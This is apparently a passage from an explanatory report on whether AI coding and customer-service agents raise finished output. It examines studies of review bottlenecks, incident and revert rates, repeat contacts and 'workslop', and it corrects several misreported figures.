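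Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, although pull requests were no larger than before.

### What changed between August and November

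Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November. The revision's findings in the table come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a software developer's summary. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast page, gives the same numbers of developers and firms.

| | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| End of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
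| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The change in resolved issues matters most. In August, the paper supported the claim that agents produced more code but did not measurably increase finished work. If the November estimate holds, resolved issues did increase, but by well under half as much as pull requests.

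The two versions do not strictly contradict each other. If "borderline" means the usual 95% confidence interval just reaches zero, the interval runs from zero to about 27% and overlaps with the range the August version allowed. But the 13.7% estimate is above the August limit of 12%, so people should no longer cite the August result as proof that agents add nothing to output.

Better agents could explain the higher estimate, since the revision adds five months of data from a period of rapid improvement. Agent use also grew. The share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September, according to GitHub figures cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). But the set of firms changed too, which could have moved the estimate without any change in the technology.

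### A longer queue cannot hold all the extra code

Woodruff writes that the additional code goes into a queue. Pull requests rose 35.7% and took 56.1% longer to approve, so by Little's law about 2.1 times as many were open at once.

That accounts for only a small part of the extra work. A team that used to open ten pull requests a day and approve each after one day would have had ten open at any time. With the November increases, it would open 13.6 a day and have about 21 open, a one-time rise of 11. Over a month of 20 working days, it would open 71 more than before, so the other 60 must have left the queue.

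Slow review by itself only delays work. If every change takes an extra half day to approve, finished changes arrive half a day late, but just as many arrive each month. If output lags behind code month after month, developers must be abandoning some pull requests, opening more per issue, or doing work that no issue records.

The November estimates would fit the second of these possibilities. They imply 19% more pull requests and 27% more lines of code per resolved issue. Some of the extra code could be useful, such as additional tests. The team would have to read and maintain the rest without delivering more to its customers.

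### How review can use up a coding gain

Chen and Stratton's own explanation is a production model in which AI changes both the speed of drafting and the quality of the drafts. Every draft has to pass review before it becomes output, and a worse draft takes more review. The following simplified version uses invented numbers. Ten people divide their time between drafting and review in whatever proportion finishes the most changes, so

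changes finished per day = 10 / (days to draft a change + days to review it).

| Situation | Days to draft | Days to review | Finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Faster drafts of the same quality | 0.5 | 0.25 | 13.3 |
| Faster drafts that need twice the review | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Faster drafts that need three times the review | 0.5 | 0.75 | 8 |

Doubling the speed of drafting raises output by two-thirds if quality stays the same. In the last row, extra review takes up the entire half day saved on drafting, so the team finishes no more than before.

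These figures assume that people move from drafting to review as needed. Before agents, the best division was eight people drafting and two reviewing. If those two remain the only reviewers and each change needs half a day of review, the team finishes four changes a day, half as many as before it had agents.

Firms shifted work toward review. Woodruff cites the revision's estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. But a firm can't add review capacity just by asking someone from another team, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code.

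Pipeline Mag argues that the real problem is the quality of drafts and that adding reviewers may be the wrong remedy. Judging by the August figures, volume seems to matter about as much. If reviewers send back 13% of submissions in each round, 100 pull requests need about 115 reviews. With 23% more pull requests of the same quality, they need to do 141 reviews. If the share sent back also rises to 25%, they need to do 164. Of the 49 additional reviews, 26 come from volume and 23 from returned work. More reviewers would help with both, but better drafts would prevent some of the extra reviews.

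It is also unclear how much the drafts got worse. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools, which wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise in comments per pull request includes comments from those tools, and the tools wrote hardly any before agents, people were writing only about 4% more comments per pull request. The rise in requests for changes is stronger evidence of worse drafts, unless AI reviewers made many of those requests too.

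### Other explanations for the gap

Releases and issues may be poor measures of finished software. An online shop that installs each new version on its own servers may never publish a release on GitHub, even if its customers receive many improvements. Jira issues avoid that problem because they normally close once the work is in production, but teams do not file an issue for everything. Agents make it easy to tidy old code or build a small internal tool that nobody would have written a ticket for. Such work would increase the number of pull requests but not the number of resolved issues.

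Developers could also have completed larger issues instead of more of them. Chen and Stratton tested this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no sign that issues had become longer after adoption. They reported the test in August, when the estimated rise in the number of issues was still insignificant. The test would miss cases where a developer asked for a simple postcode check but, because the agent made it easy, ended up with support for 30 countries under the same ticket.

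Growth in size is a more serious possibility for releases. Interactive agents raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%, so each release would contain about 74% more commits if both estimates applied to the same people. Demirer and colleagues point out that commits did not become smaller, so developers were not just dividing the same work into more pieces. But they do not measure how much a release contains. Some of the apparent loss between commits and releases may reflect new features that developers saved for a larger release.

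Stricter approval rules could have slowed review even if agents wrote good code. According to Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the firm required senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits had caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week.

Pipeline Mag notes that GitHub developers show a similar gap between code and releases, which makes it harder to blame company rules alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because open-source projects have a shortage of reviewers and rules of their own. The junior engineer's firm also made its rule in response to failures, accepting slower throughput to reduce instability, so the delay was still an indirect consequence of the agents' code.

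Firms might have used the productivity gain to shrink their teams rather than produce more software. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so modest cuts to engineering teams remain possible.

Finally, the benefits may arrive late. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits jump as soon as developers adopt an agent, while releases rise gradually over the following months. Their estimates stop 30 weeks after adoption, so they would miss a program that takes a year to build. The higher figure for resolved issues in Chen and Stratton's revision is also consistent with a delay. A delay of a few months is more plausible for new products than for bug fixes, which make up much of a team's ordinary work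 and can be finished in days.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Problems with releases as a measure do not affect Jira issues, and company approval rules do not apply to most public repositories. The two studies have different weaknesses, but their results agree in direction, which is good evidence that a gain in coding speed overstates the gain in finished software. The size of the difference is much less certain.

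### Lost throughput or more instability?

In both studies, finished output rose less than the amount of code did, or did not clearly rise. Neither study found that it fell. The teams missed part of a possible gain in throughput, so an organization that adopted agents and finished 14% more issues would still be ahead if the added output justified the money spent on agents and the time spent on extra review.

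Neither study measured instability as DORA defines it. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Chen and Stratton measured review rework and found a rise in returned pull requests, which could mean that more faults will reach customers or that reviewers are catching them.

According to Woodruff, the November revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was slightly lower than before. A few days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams were approving AI code with little scrutiny and breaking more as a result. After reading the revision, Woodruff withdrew the claim that this was true of most teams.

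Stable bug reports are reassuring, but they don't measure incidents. A tester may file a bug in Jira before release, while an engineer who fixes a broken checkout page at night may file nothing. As Woodruff points out, the paper has no incident data, and firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

If developers bundle their extra commits into larger releases, the change fail rate could also rise even if the code is no worse. Neither GitHub's count of releases nor Jira's count of resolved issues would show that.

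## Do failures, rework and incidents rise?

Two sets of work records cover what happens after code is merged, and they seem to conflict. In one, incidents per pull request more than tripled as AI use grew. In the other, a company doubled its pull requests, and the share that undid earlier work did not rise. The conflict is partly due to different units, since the rate per change can fall while the count per developer or per month rises.

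### A steep rise in Faros' customer data

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) reports a steep rise in bugs and incidents. Faros sells software for analysing engineering work, and its data cover 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 customer teams over about two years. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7% and bugs per developer by 54%. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and incidents per month by 57.9%.

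AI adoption has mostly grown over time, so Faros is largely comparing earlier quarters with later ones. A company that gained customers or began to log incidents more carefully would show a rise whether or not its developers used AI. Chen and Stratton's November revision, which did compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted agents, found no significant change in bug reports per developer. That is a reason to suspect that some of Faros' 54% rise would have happened without AI.

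Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use and data from at least six companies, so a quality measure that stayed flat would not appear. Not every figure draws on all 22,000 developers. For example, only about a tenth of the dataset had deployment records.

The data mostly describe people working with AI, since agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own. But many developers used tools such as Cursor and Claude Code in agent mode, where the tool edits files directly.

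### Two incident figures that do not fit together

Total incidents equal pull requests multiplied by incidents per pull request. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by 54%. But Faros found that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If teams stayed the same size, that increase and the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request, not 242.7%.

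The bug figures are also consistent with each other. A 28.7% rise in bugs per pull request and 16.2% more pull requests would give about 50% more bugs per developer, close to the reported 54%.

Faros may have averaged the teams' percentage changes, which gives great weight to teams that started with few incidents. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 8, a 700% rise, and another goes from 20 to 18, a 10% fall. The average change is a 345% rise. But if each team merges 100 pull requests, their total rises only 24%, from 21 incidents to 26. Different companies may also have supplied the data for different measures. An organization should therefore not use this figure to predict that its own incidents per pull request will triple.

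Faros also describes the increase as a tripling of the probability of an incident for each merged pull request. But incidents caused by old faults or supplier outages also raise the ratio of incidents to pull requests, so the ratio does not measure that probability.

The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, and Faros did not adjust for this. With 28.7% more bugs per pull request, bugs per changed line would have fallen by about 15%. This suggests that the rise in bugs per pull request could come entirely from larger changes. The code may not have improved, though, because agents tend to write wordier code.

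Deployments per week fell by 11.7% in the teams that recorded them. If those teams also merged 16.2% more pull requests, each deployment contained about 32% more of them, and each pull request was larger. The share of deployments that fail could then rise even if the code was no worse, as in the earlier example where a team bundled four changes into each deployment.

### What Faros recorded about rework

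The largest number in the report is an 861% rise in code churn, which Faros defines as the ratio of lines deleted to lines added. Developers might be replacing inadequate AI code, or using AI to clear out old code that nobody previously had time to tidy. Faros acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Two smaller increases are easier to interpret. The share of tickets reopened after being marked complete rose by 12.6%, and the number of tasks per developer that went back to "in progress" from a later stage rose by 13.8%. Both measures mix rework during review with repairs after release, so neither can substitute for DORA's rework rate.

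### Newer data, and what a smaller increase means

Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reports a later analysis of the most recent 12 months. Incidents per pull request rose by 14.5%, while monthly incidents rose by 125.4%, which would be consistent with the number of pull requests nearly doubling. The average time to resolve an incident also rose by 25.8%. If the increases in monthly incidents and resolution time apply to the same organizations, they spent 2.8 times as much time on incidents as before.

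The 242.7% and 14.5% figures both measure growth in incidents per pull request, not the level of risk. The drop between them therefore does not establish that individual changes are safer now than during the initial shift to AI, as Faros suggests they may be. If a team started at 2 incidents per 100 pull requests and went through both increases, its rate would rise to 6.9 and then to 7.8, so its changes would be riskier after the second increase than before it.

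Bugs per pull request grew faster in the newer data, by 43.9%. Pull request size grew by 71.8%, so bugs per changed line would again have fallen, by about 16%.

### How the figures changed in retelling

The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request comes from Faros' analysis, completed in March 2026, though some articles credit it to DORA's 2025 survey. DORA did find higher instability among heavier AI users, but it asked about failed and unplanned deployments, and it collected its answers months before Faros finished. The confusion may come from Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which discusses DORA's survey alongside Faros' own records. A table in that article lists incidents per pull request as "not measured" in Faros' 2025 data.

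The bug figure has been misreported in a different way. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that the defect rate per developer rose "from 9% to 54%". Those are two separate increases in bugs per developer, one of 9% in Faros' 2025 dataset and one of 54% in its 2026 dataset, which covers a different set of teams. A team that began with ten bugs per developer would have ended with 10.9 in the first case and 15.4 in the second, whereas Osmani's wording implies a sixfold increase.

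### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

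Because the developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare how each one's output changed after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In the researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

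Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company, and the share did not rise when developers adopted AI. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the model that He and colleagues fitted to the individual types of work implies 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts. The number of reverts per developer therefore rose even though their share fell by about a fifth.

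The company's total merged pull requests reached 3.1 times the early-2025 level, partly because it had more active developers. Unless the share of pull requests that were reverted fell by more than two-thirds, the company had more reverts each month than before.

Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, growing faster than any other type of work. Their share of pull requests rose from about 14% to about 20%. The researchers sorted pull requests by title, and AI writes clearer titles than people do, so some of this rise may come from fixes that were previously hard to identify. They also had no records from the company's issue tracker and could not tell whether the fixes repaired faults in new AI code or old faults that developers finally had time to fix.

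To look for faults in AI code, He and colleagues checked whether pull request authors soon had to repair their own work. Within seven days of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs. This check misses any fault that a colleague fixed or that surfaced after the two weeks the researchers examined.

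### What happened to review

The company had three times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. Management relied mostly on automated review to make up the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

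The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Among changes that got a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. The company kept its overall times down by letting more changes skip substantive review.

Reverts did not become more common relative to the number of changes, even though reviewers were overloaded and AI was checking AI, conditions close to those in which the earlier examples gave reason to expect trouble. Automated reviewers may have caught most of the faults that people would have caught, or the remaining faults may be of a kind that rarely leads to a revert. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a slower one. The company was also an unusually favourable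 setting, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories, where output grew most.

### Why reverts, bugs, failed deployments and incidents disagree

One event can count under some measures and not others. The table shows how five events at the online shop would normally count.

| Event | Revert | Bug report | Failed deployment | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A release locks out foreign customers, and an engineer writes an urgent fix | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
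| The same release fails, and the team reinstalls the previous version, then corrects the code | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| A developer undoes a merged change before its release | Yes | No | No | No |
| A customer reports a misaligned button, which the team fixes in the next regular release | No | Yes | No | No |
| The payment provider's service goes down | No | No | No | Yes |

The first row is an example of fixing forward, in which a team repairs a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Agents could make this more common because they write repairs quickly. Large changes are also difficult to undo once other work depends on them. A team that fixes forward could therefore have more failures but a lower revert share. At the company, bug fixes rose much more than reverts, which would fit this explanation but would also fit a team clearing its backlog of old bugs.

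The revert share also doesn't show whose work failed. He and colleagues counted the pull requests that reverted earlier changes, not the ones that were reverted, so a person's revert of an AI change and an agent's revert of a person's change look the same in the total.

The main results seem to contradict each other much less when they are sorted by unit. The changes per pull request for He and colleagues are calculated from their estimates per developer.

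| Source | Per pull request | Per developer | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faros, March 2026 analysis | Bugs +28.7%, incidents +242.7% | Bugs +54% | Incidents +57.9% |
| Faros, newer analysis | Bugs +43.9%, incidents +14.5% | Not given | Incidents +125.4% |
| He and colleagues | Reverts about −20%, bug fixes about +46% | Reverts about +40%, bug fixes about +160% | Not given |

Every count in the table rises, whether per developer or per month. The evidence conflicts mainly on the risk per change, and the most striking estimate, 242.7%, is also the least consistent with its source's other figures. The evidence therefore supports a moderate rise in the number of failures better than a large rise in the risk per change. None of these figures is a change fail rate, because neither Faros nor He and colleagues counted failures per deployment.

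### When leaders blame AI for an outage

Survey results are much more dramatic. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey, commissioned by Undo, of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 81% reported an incident or outage in the previous six months linked to the use of AI coding tools.

That figure is weak evidence about whether AI code is riskier. Suppose a company has ten incidents in six months, each caused by a change, and AI wrote 15% of all its changes. If AI's changes are exactly as risky as people's, the chance that at least one of the ten incidents involves AI is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Large companies with complex systems could easily have that many incidents.

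The headline also claims more than the survey supports. Leaders reported incidents "linked to" AI tools, but that link is their own judgment. The survey is more informative about the time spent on repair. Leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code.

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring services, surveyed 200 technology leaders. According to Faros, 78% reported more incidents in production, yet 94% rated AI code above human code at review, so at least 72% gave both answers. Both answers could be correct if the extra incidents come from a larger volume of changes. The leaders could also be judging code by its appearance, since AI code is often tidy and well named even when it contains a serious mistake.

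To show that an agent's code caused an outage, investigators have to trace the failure to a particular change and find out who or what wrote it. They also need to compare AI's share of failures with its share of similar changes before they can conclude that the agent made the outage more likely. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied were labeled as AI-written, so about 90% of the failures traced to a pull request would involve AI even if its changes were no riskier than people's.

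Companies seldom have a reason to publish such a comparison. The junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's study who blamed outages on AI-generated commits gave a first-hand account of one firm's reasoning, but an interview is weaker evidence than a published incident review. Spotify and GitHub have published more detailed accounts of their failures, and they mostly describe other causes.

### Spotify's failures and the controls it changed

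Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company runs Honk, a background coding agent based on Claude. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, Honk grew out of the difficulty of writing increasingly complex scripts to change code across thousands of components.

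In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who leads technology and platforms at Spotify, describes the reliability problems that followed the change. Singer denies that AI-assisted code is inherently worse.

On June 24, podcast episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours. A scheduled batch of work was using computing power that new episodes needed, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing power each episode required, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%. Singer calls these ordinary causes. In a busy system, small losses of capacity can cause long delays. In the earlier queue model, if eight items arrive each hour and the system can process ten, an item spends an average of half an hour in the system. If capacity drops by 10%, that time doubles to an hour.

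Spotify has a system that makes the same change across many services and automatically merges most of these changes once they pass safety checks. This year, it had another failure, closer to what critics of coding agents fear, when an automated upgrade of a dependency (outside code that a program relies on) passed those checks and then failed in production, affecting users. Spotify used this system for years before adding agents to it, and Singer does not say whether an agent wrote the upgrade. The case therefore shows that automated changes can cause incidents, but not that an agent's coding error caused this one.

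AI also contributed to failures at Spotify without writing any code, because demand for AI has made computing capacity scarce across the industry. When Spotify had to move traffic out of a failed region earlier this year, it had less spare capacity than usual, and users noticed problems that would once have been trivial.

| Problem | What Spotify changed |
|---|---|
| Episodes stuck in processing without an alert | Monitoring from upload to publication, more capacity, and lower priority for batch work |
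| An automated upgrade that passed its checks and failed | Stronger safeguards, more capacity for rollbacks, and automated changes only during the owning team's working hours |
| Too little spare capacity when a region fails | Twice as much reserved capacity at the edge of the network, with less important services giving way first |

Spotify restricts automated changes to working hours, which gives up some speed for quicker recovery, because people who know the service are present when a fault appears. The restriction probably doesn't prevent many faults.

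Singer also describes how small regressions can accumulate in the mobile app even though each release looks healthy when checked on its own. For example, if every weekly release made the app start 0.5% more slowly and the alarm went off only when a single release slowed it by 2%, the app would start 30% more slowly after a year without an alarm. With twice as many releases, the same slowdown would take six months.

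Spotify has an incentive to defend its use of AI, and Singer gives no failure rates for before and after the increase in changes. The specific admissions are still useful because they identify controls that Spotify found inadequate as it made changes faster.

### GitHub's outages and the load on shared services

A team can also lose service because of other users' agents. GitHub had five incidents in August 2026. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) attributes them mainly to rapid growth in the use of Copilot and Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds and tests.

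On August 6, a routine deployment reduced capacity in one data centre. The services behind Actions were already close to their limits, so the failure spread and disrupted builds, code review and other functions for about nine hours. This would count as a failed deployment even if the new code contained no mistake, and the same deployment might have caused no trouble on a system with more spare capacity.

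On August 17, peak traffic exceeded the limits of the equipment that distributes requests among servers. At the worst point, 56% of incoming requests failed, and about 29,000 organizations saw errors. An old bug worsened the failures by making programs resend failed requests too aggressively. Retries add up the way returned work does in a review queue. If 56% of requests failed and each was resent until it succeeded, the servers would face about 2.3 times the original traffic (1/(1 − 0.56)).

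Total load does not fully explain that month's outages. The August 20 incident began with an outage of a database run by a supplier, and a storage configuration problem slowed the recovery. Smith does not identify agent-written code as a cause of any of the outages.

Agents probably added to the load, since every pull request they open can start another round of automated tests. But Smith does not separate agents' use of Actions from people's, so how much agents contributed is unknown. It is plausible that AI coding contributed to these outages, but that would not mean AI wrote the faulty code.

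The GitHub incident on August 6 could have stopped an online shop from building or releasing software, even if the shop reviewed every change carefully and never used an agent. If its checkout page had broken that morning, the fix might have had to wait for GitHub to recover.

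## Does the same gap appear outside software?

Customer service offers the best evidence outside software, because companies log each contact and can tell when a customer returns with the same problem. In office work, one person's report is often the starting point for another's, but few organizations record what happens to a document after its author sends it.

### Measures for service and office work

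Suppose a customer asks an online shop about a missing parcel. An AI agent replies within seconds that the parcel is on its way, and the customer closes the chat satisfied. If the parcel never arrives, the customer will contact the shop again, probably angrier, and a person may have to sort it out. A test that scored only the first chat would count that chat as a success.

The table lists measures that would catch the failure or its cost, with the closest equivalents in software.

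| Measure | Definition | Rough software equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases fully resolved | Problems settled in a given period without the customer having to return | Throughput |
| Repeat contact rate | Share of contacts after which the same customer returns with the same problem within a set time | Rework rate |
| Escalation rate | Share of contacts that an AI system passes to a person, or a worker to a supervisor | Changes passed to a senior reviewer |
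| Complaints | Customers' reports of poor service | Bug reports |
| Correction time | Hours that people spend checking, fixing or redoing work | Time spent on review and repair |

### Faster chats, but as many repeat contacts

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence of gains per worker. It studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the workers could edit or ignore. The assistant helped workers resolve 15% more problems per hour, and the less skilled and less experienced improved by 30%. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

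Problems resolved per hour is a better measure than chats per hour, since a worker gets no credit for a quick chat that leaves the problem unresolved. Customers also became less likely to ask for a supervisor, so the workers were not getting faster by escalating difficult customers.

Two later experiments at Alibaba also tracked repeat contacts. In early 2024, the company gave a randomly chosen half of 5,940 fairly new service workers an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workers with access identified the problem 8.2% sooner but finished the chat only 1.1% sooner, or about six seconds. Their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days, normally 38%, did not change significantly.

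Ni and colleagues think the reason is that Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same. A worker who understands a complaint sooner still can't approve a refund that the rules forbid. The effects were also small because workers used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats.

For the fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Those who used it spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small decline among skilled workers, but the size of the effect here is doubtful. If each fifth of the workers counts equally, and the insignificant effect on the second-best fifth was near zero, the average effect on ratings across all five groups is about 0.16 points, almost four times the overall estimate.

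### When an agent handles the chat

Alibaba's second experiment tested an agent that talked to customers directly. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent on standardized problems while still answering other customers themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, measured all of these workers' chats, including those the agent took no part in, so the experiment is close to a system-level evaluation.

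| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent (5.8%) | −16.8% | No significant change | −0.41 |
| All others (94.2%) | −1.8% | No significant change | +0.09 |
| Total | −3.2% | No significant change | No significant change |

Anyone who tested only the agent would have concluded that it saved time but annoyed customers, and would have missed the benefit to everyone else, who got a less distracted worker. In this case the agent looked worse on its own tasks than in the workflow as a whole.

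The overall saving depends on the repeat rate staying about the same. In this experiment, 43% of chats led to another chat. If every chat is equally likely to lead to another, 100 new problems produce about 175 chats, by the same arithmetic as for returned pull requests. A repeat rate of 45% would produce about 182 chats, enough to cancel the 3.2% saving. The estimated change in the repeat rate was close to zero, so the saving was probably real.

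Workers took control of 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent began. Wang and colleagues compared each of the agent's chats with a similar one that an unassisted worker had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
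| A worker stepped in without a prompt | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The agent saved time only on the 35% of its chats that it finished alone. The rest took longer than they would have if a person had handled them throughout.

Chats with frustrated customers went worst, and the software usually flagged them only after several fruitless exchanges. The workers who took over then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalated chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Late detection may therefore make an agent's mistake more damaging in customer service, as it does in software.

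These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment's main results, because the customers who became frustrated were not selected at random. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, but they could not know which of the unassisted workers' customers would have lost patience with an agent. People who are easily frustrated may give low ratings and come back more often no matter who serves them. The agent is also more than two years old, and a current one would probably need help less often.

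### Test scores that did predict live results

At Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, agents that did better in tests also did better with customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for people whose bank card has not arrived. The team used AI graders to check conversations for specific failures, such as not reissuing a card properly, and adjusted the graders to agree with the bank's specialists. The team then tried versions of the agent on real customers.

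Versions with fewer test failures had higher satisfaction scores. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the first, and satisfaction rose by 37 points. The self-service rate, the share of problems resolved without a person, rose by 29 points.

This is good evidence that a task-level evaluation built from a company's own cases can predict results in use. However, the first version was easy to beat, since it could look up general information and transfer customers but could not act on a card. The link between test scores and results in use also varied by type of work. Nubank's debt management agent reduced test failures by only 3.5 points, yet satisfaction rose by 40. So a test may identify the better version of an agent without predicting how much customers will notice the difference.

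Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can raise an agent's satisfaction score by sending difficult or angry customers to human workers, who then have more cases and harder ones. That does not explain the result for missing cards, where the self-service rate also rose. But a self-service rate can mislead too, if the company counts customers who gave up as helped. The researchers, most of them Nubank employees, report neither repeat contact rates for the card agent nor the workers' total load.

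### Commonwealth Bank and the 2,000 calls

Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 customer service jobs because of a voice bot and had to reverse the decision within weeks. The bot went live in June 2025 to find out what callers wanted and direct them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also verified callers' identities and handled balance checks, according to MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*. The bank announced the redundancies in July.

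The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, management admitted that it had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months.

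Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose workers normally answered 50,000 calls a week. If demand grew by 5,000 calls for reasons unrelated to the bot, and the bot handled 2,000, workers would have faced 53,000 calls, which is more than before but fewer than they would have faced without the bot. Settling the question would require weekly totals, which neither side gave in these statements.

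Even if the bank's figure was correct, it does little to justify the cuts. 2,000 calls a week divided among 45 people is about 44 calls each. To fill 35 hours a week on the phone, those calls would have to average 47 minutes, far longer than a balance check takes. The bank may also have counted time the bot saved on other calls by verifying callers in advance.

The case is a clear example of planning around a gain at one step without checking the total load. It is not evidence that the bot made mistakes or caused the rise in calls, although in principle it could have. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites call-centre research in which voice AI could reduce complaints, but speech-recognition failures led to more complaints and more demand for human help.

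### Poor work passed to colleagues

In an office, one person may save time with AI and leave someone else to fix the result. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) defines "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The article draws on an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, which BetterUp, a company that sells coaching and training to employers, ran with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025.

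According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month. They reported spending an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance, about 20 minutes more than BetterUp says the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If that is right, the organization loses time even when the sender produces the workslop instantly.

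The answers involve a lot of guesswork, because recipients had to judge whether AI was responsible and how long somebody else's work would have taken. People also sent each other poor reports before AI, and the published figures don't include a comparison with those.

BetterUp's cost figures also appear inconsistent. It puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, but $186 a month for 10,000 people is about $22 million a year. The lower total makes sense only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, in which case the average for all employees is about $75 a month.

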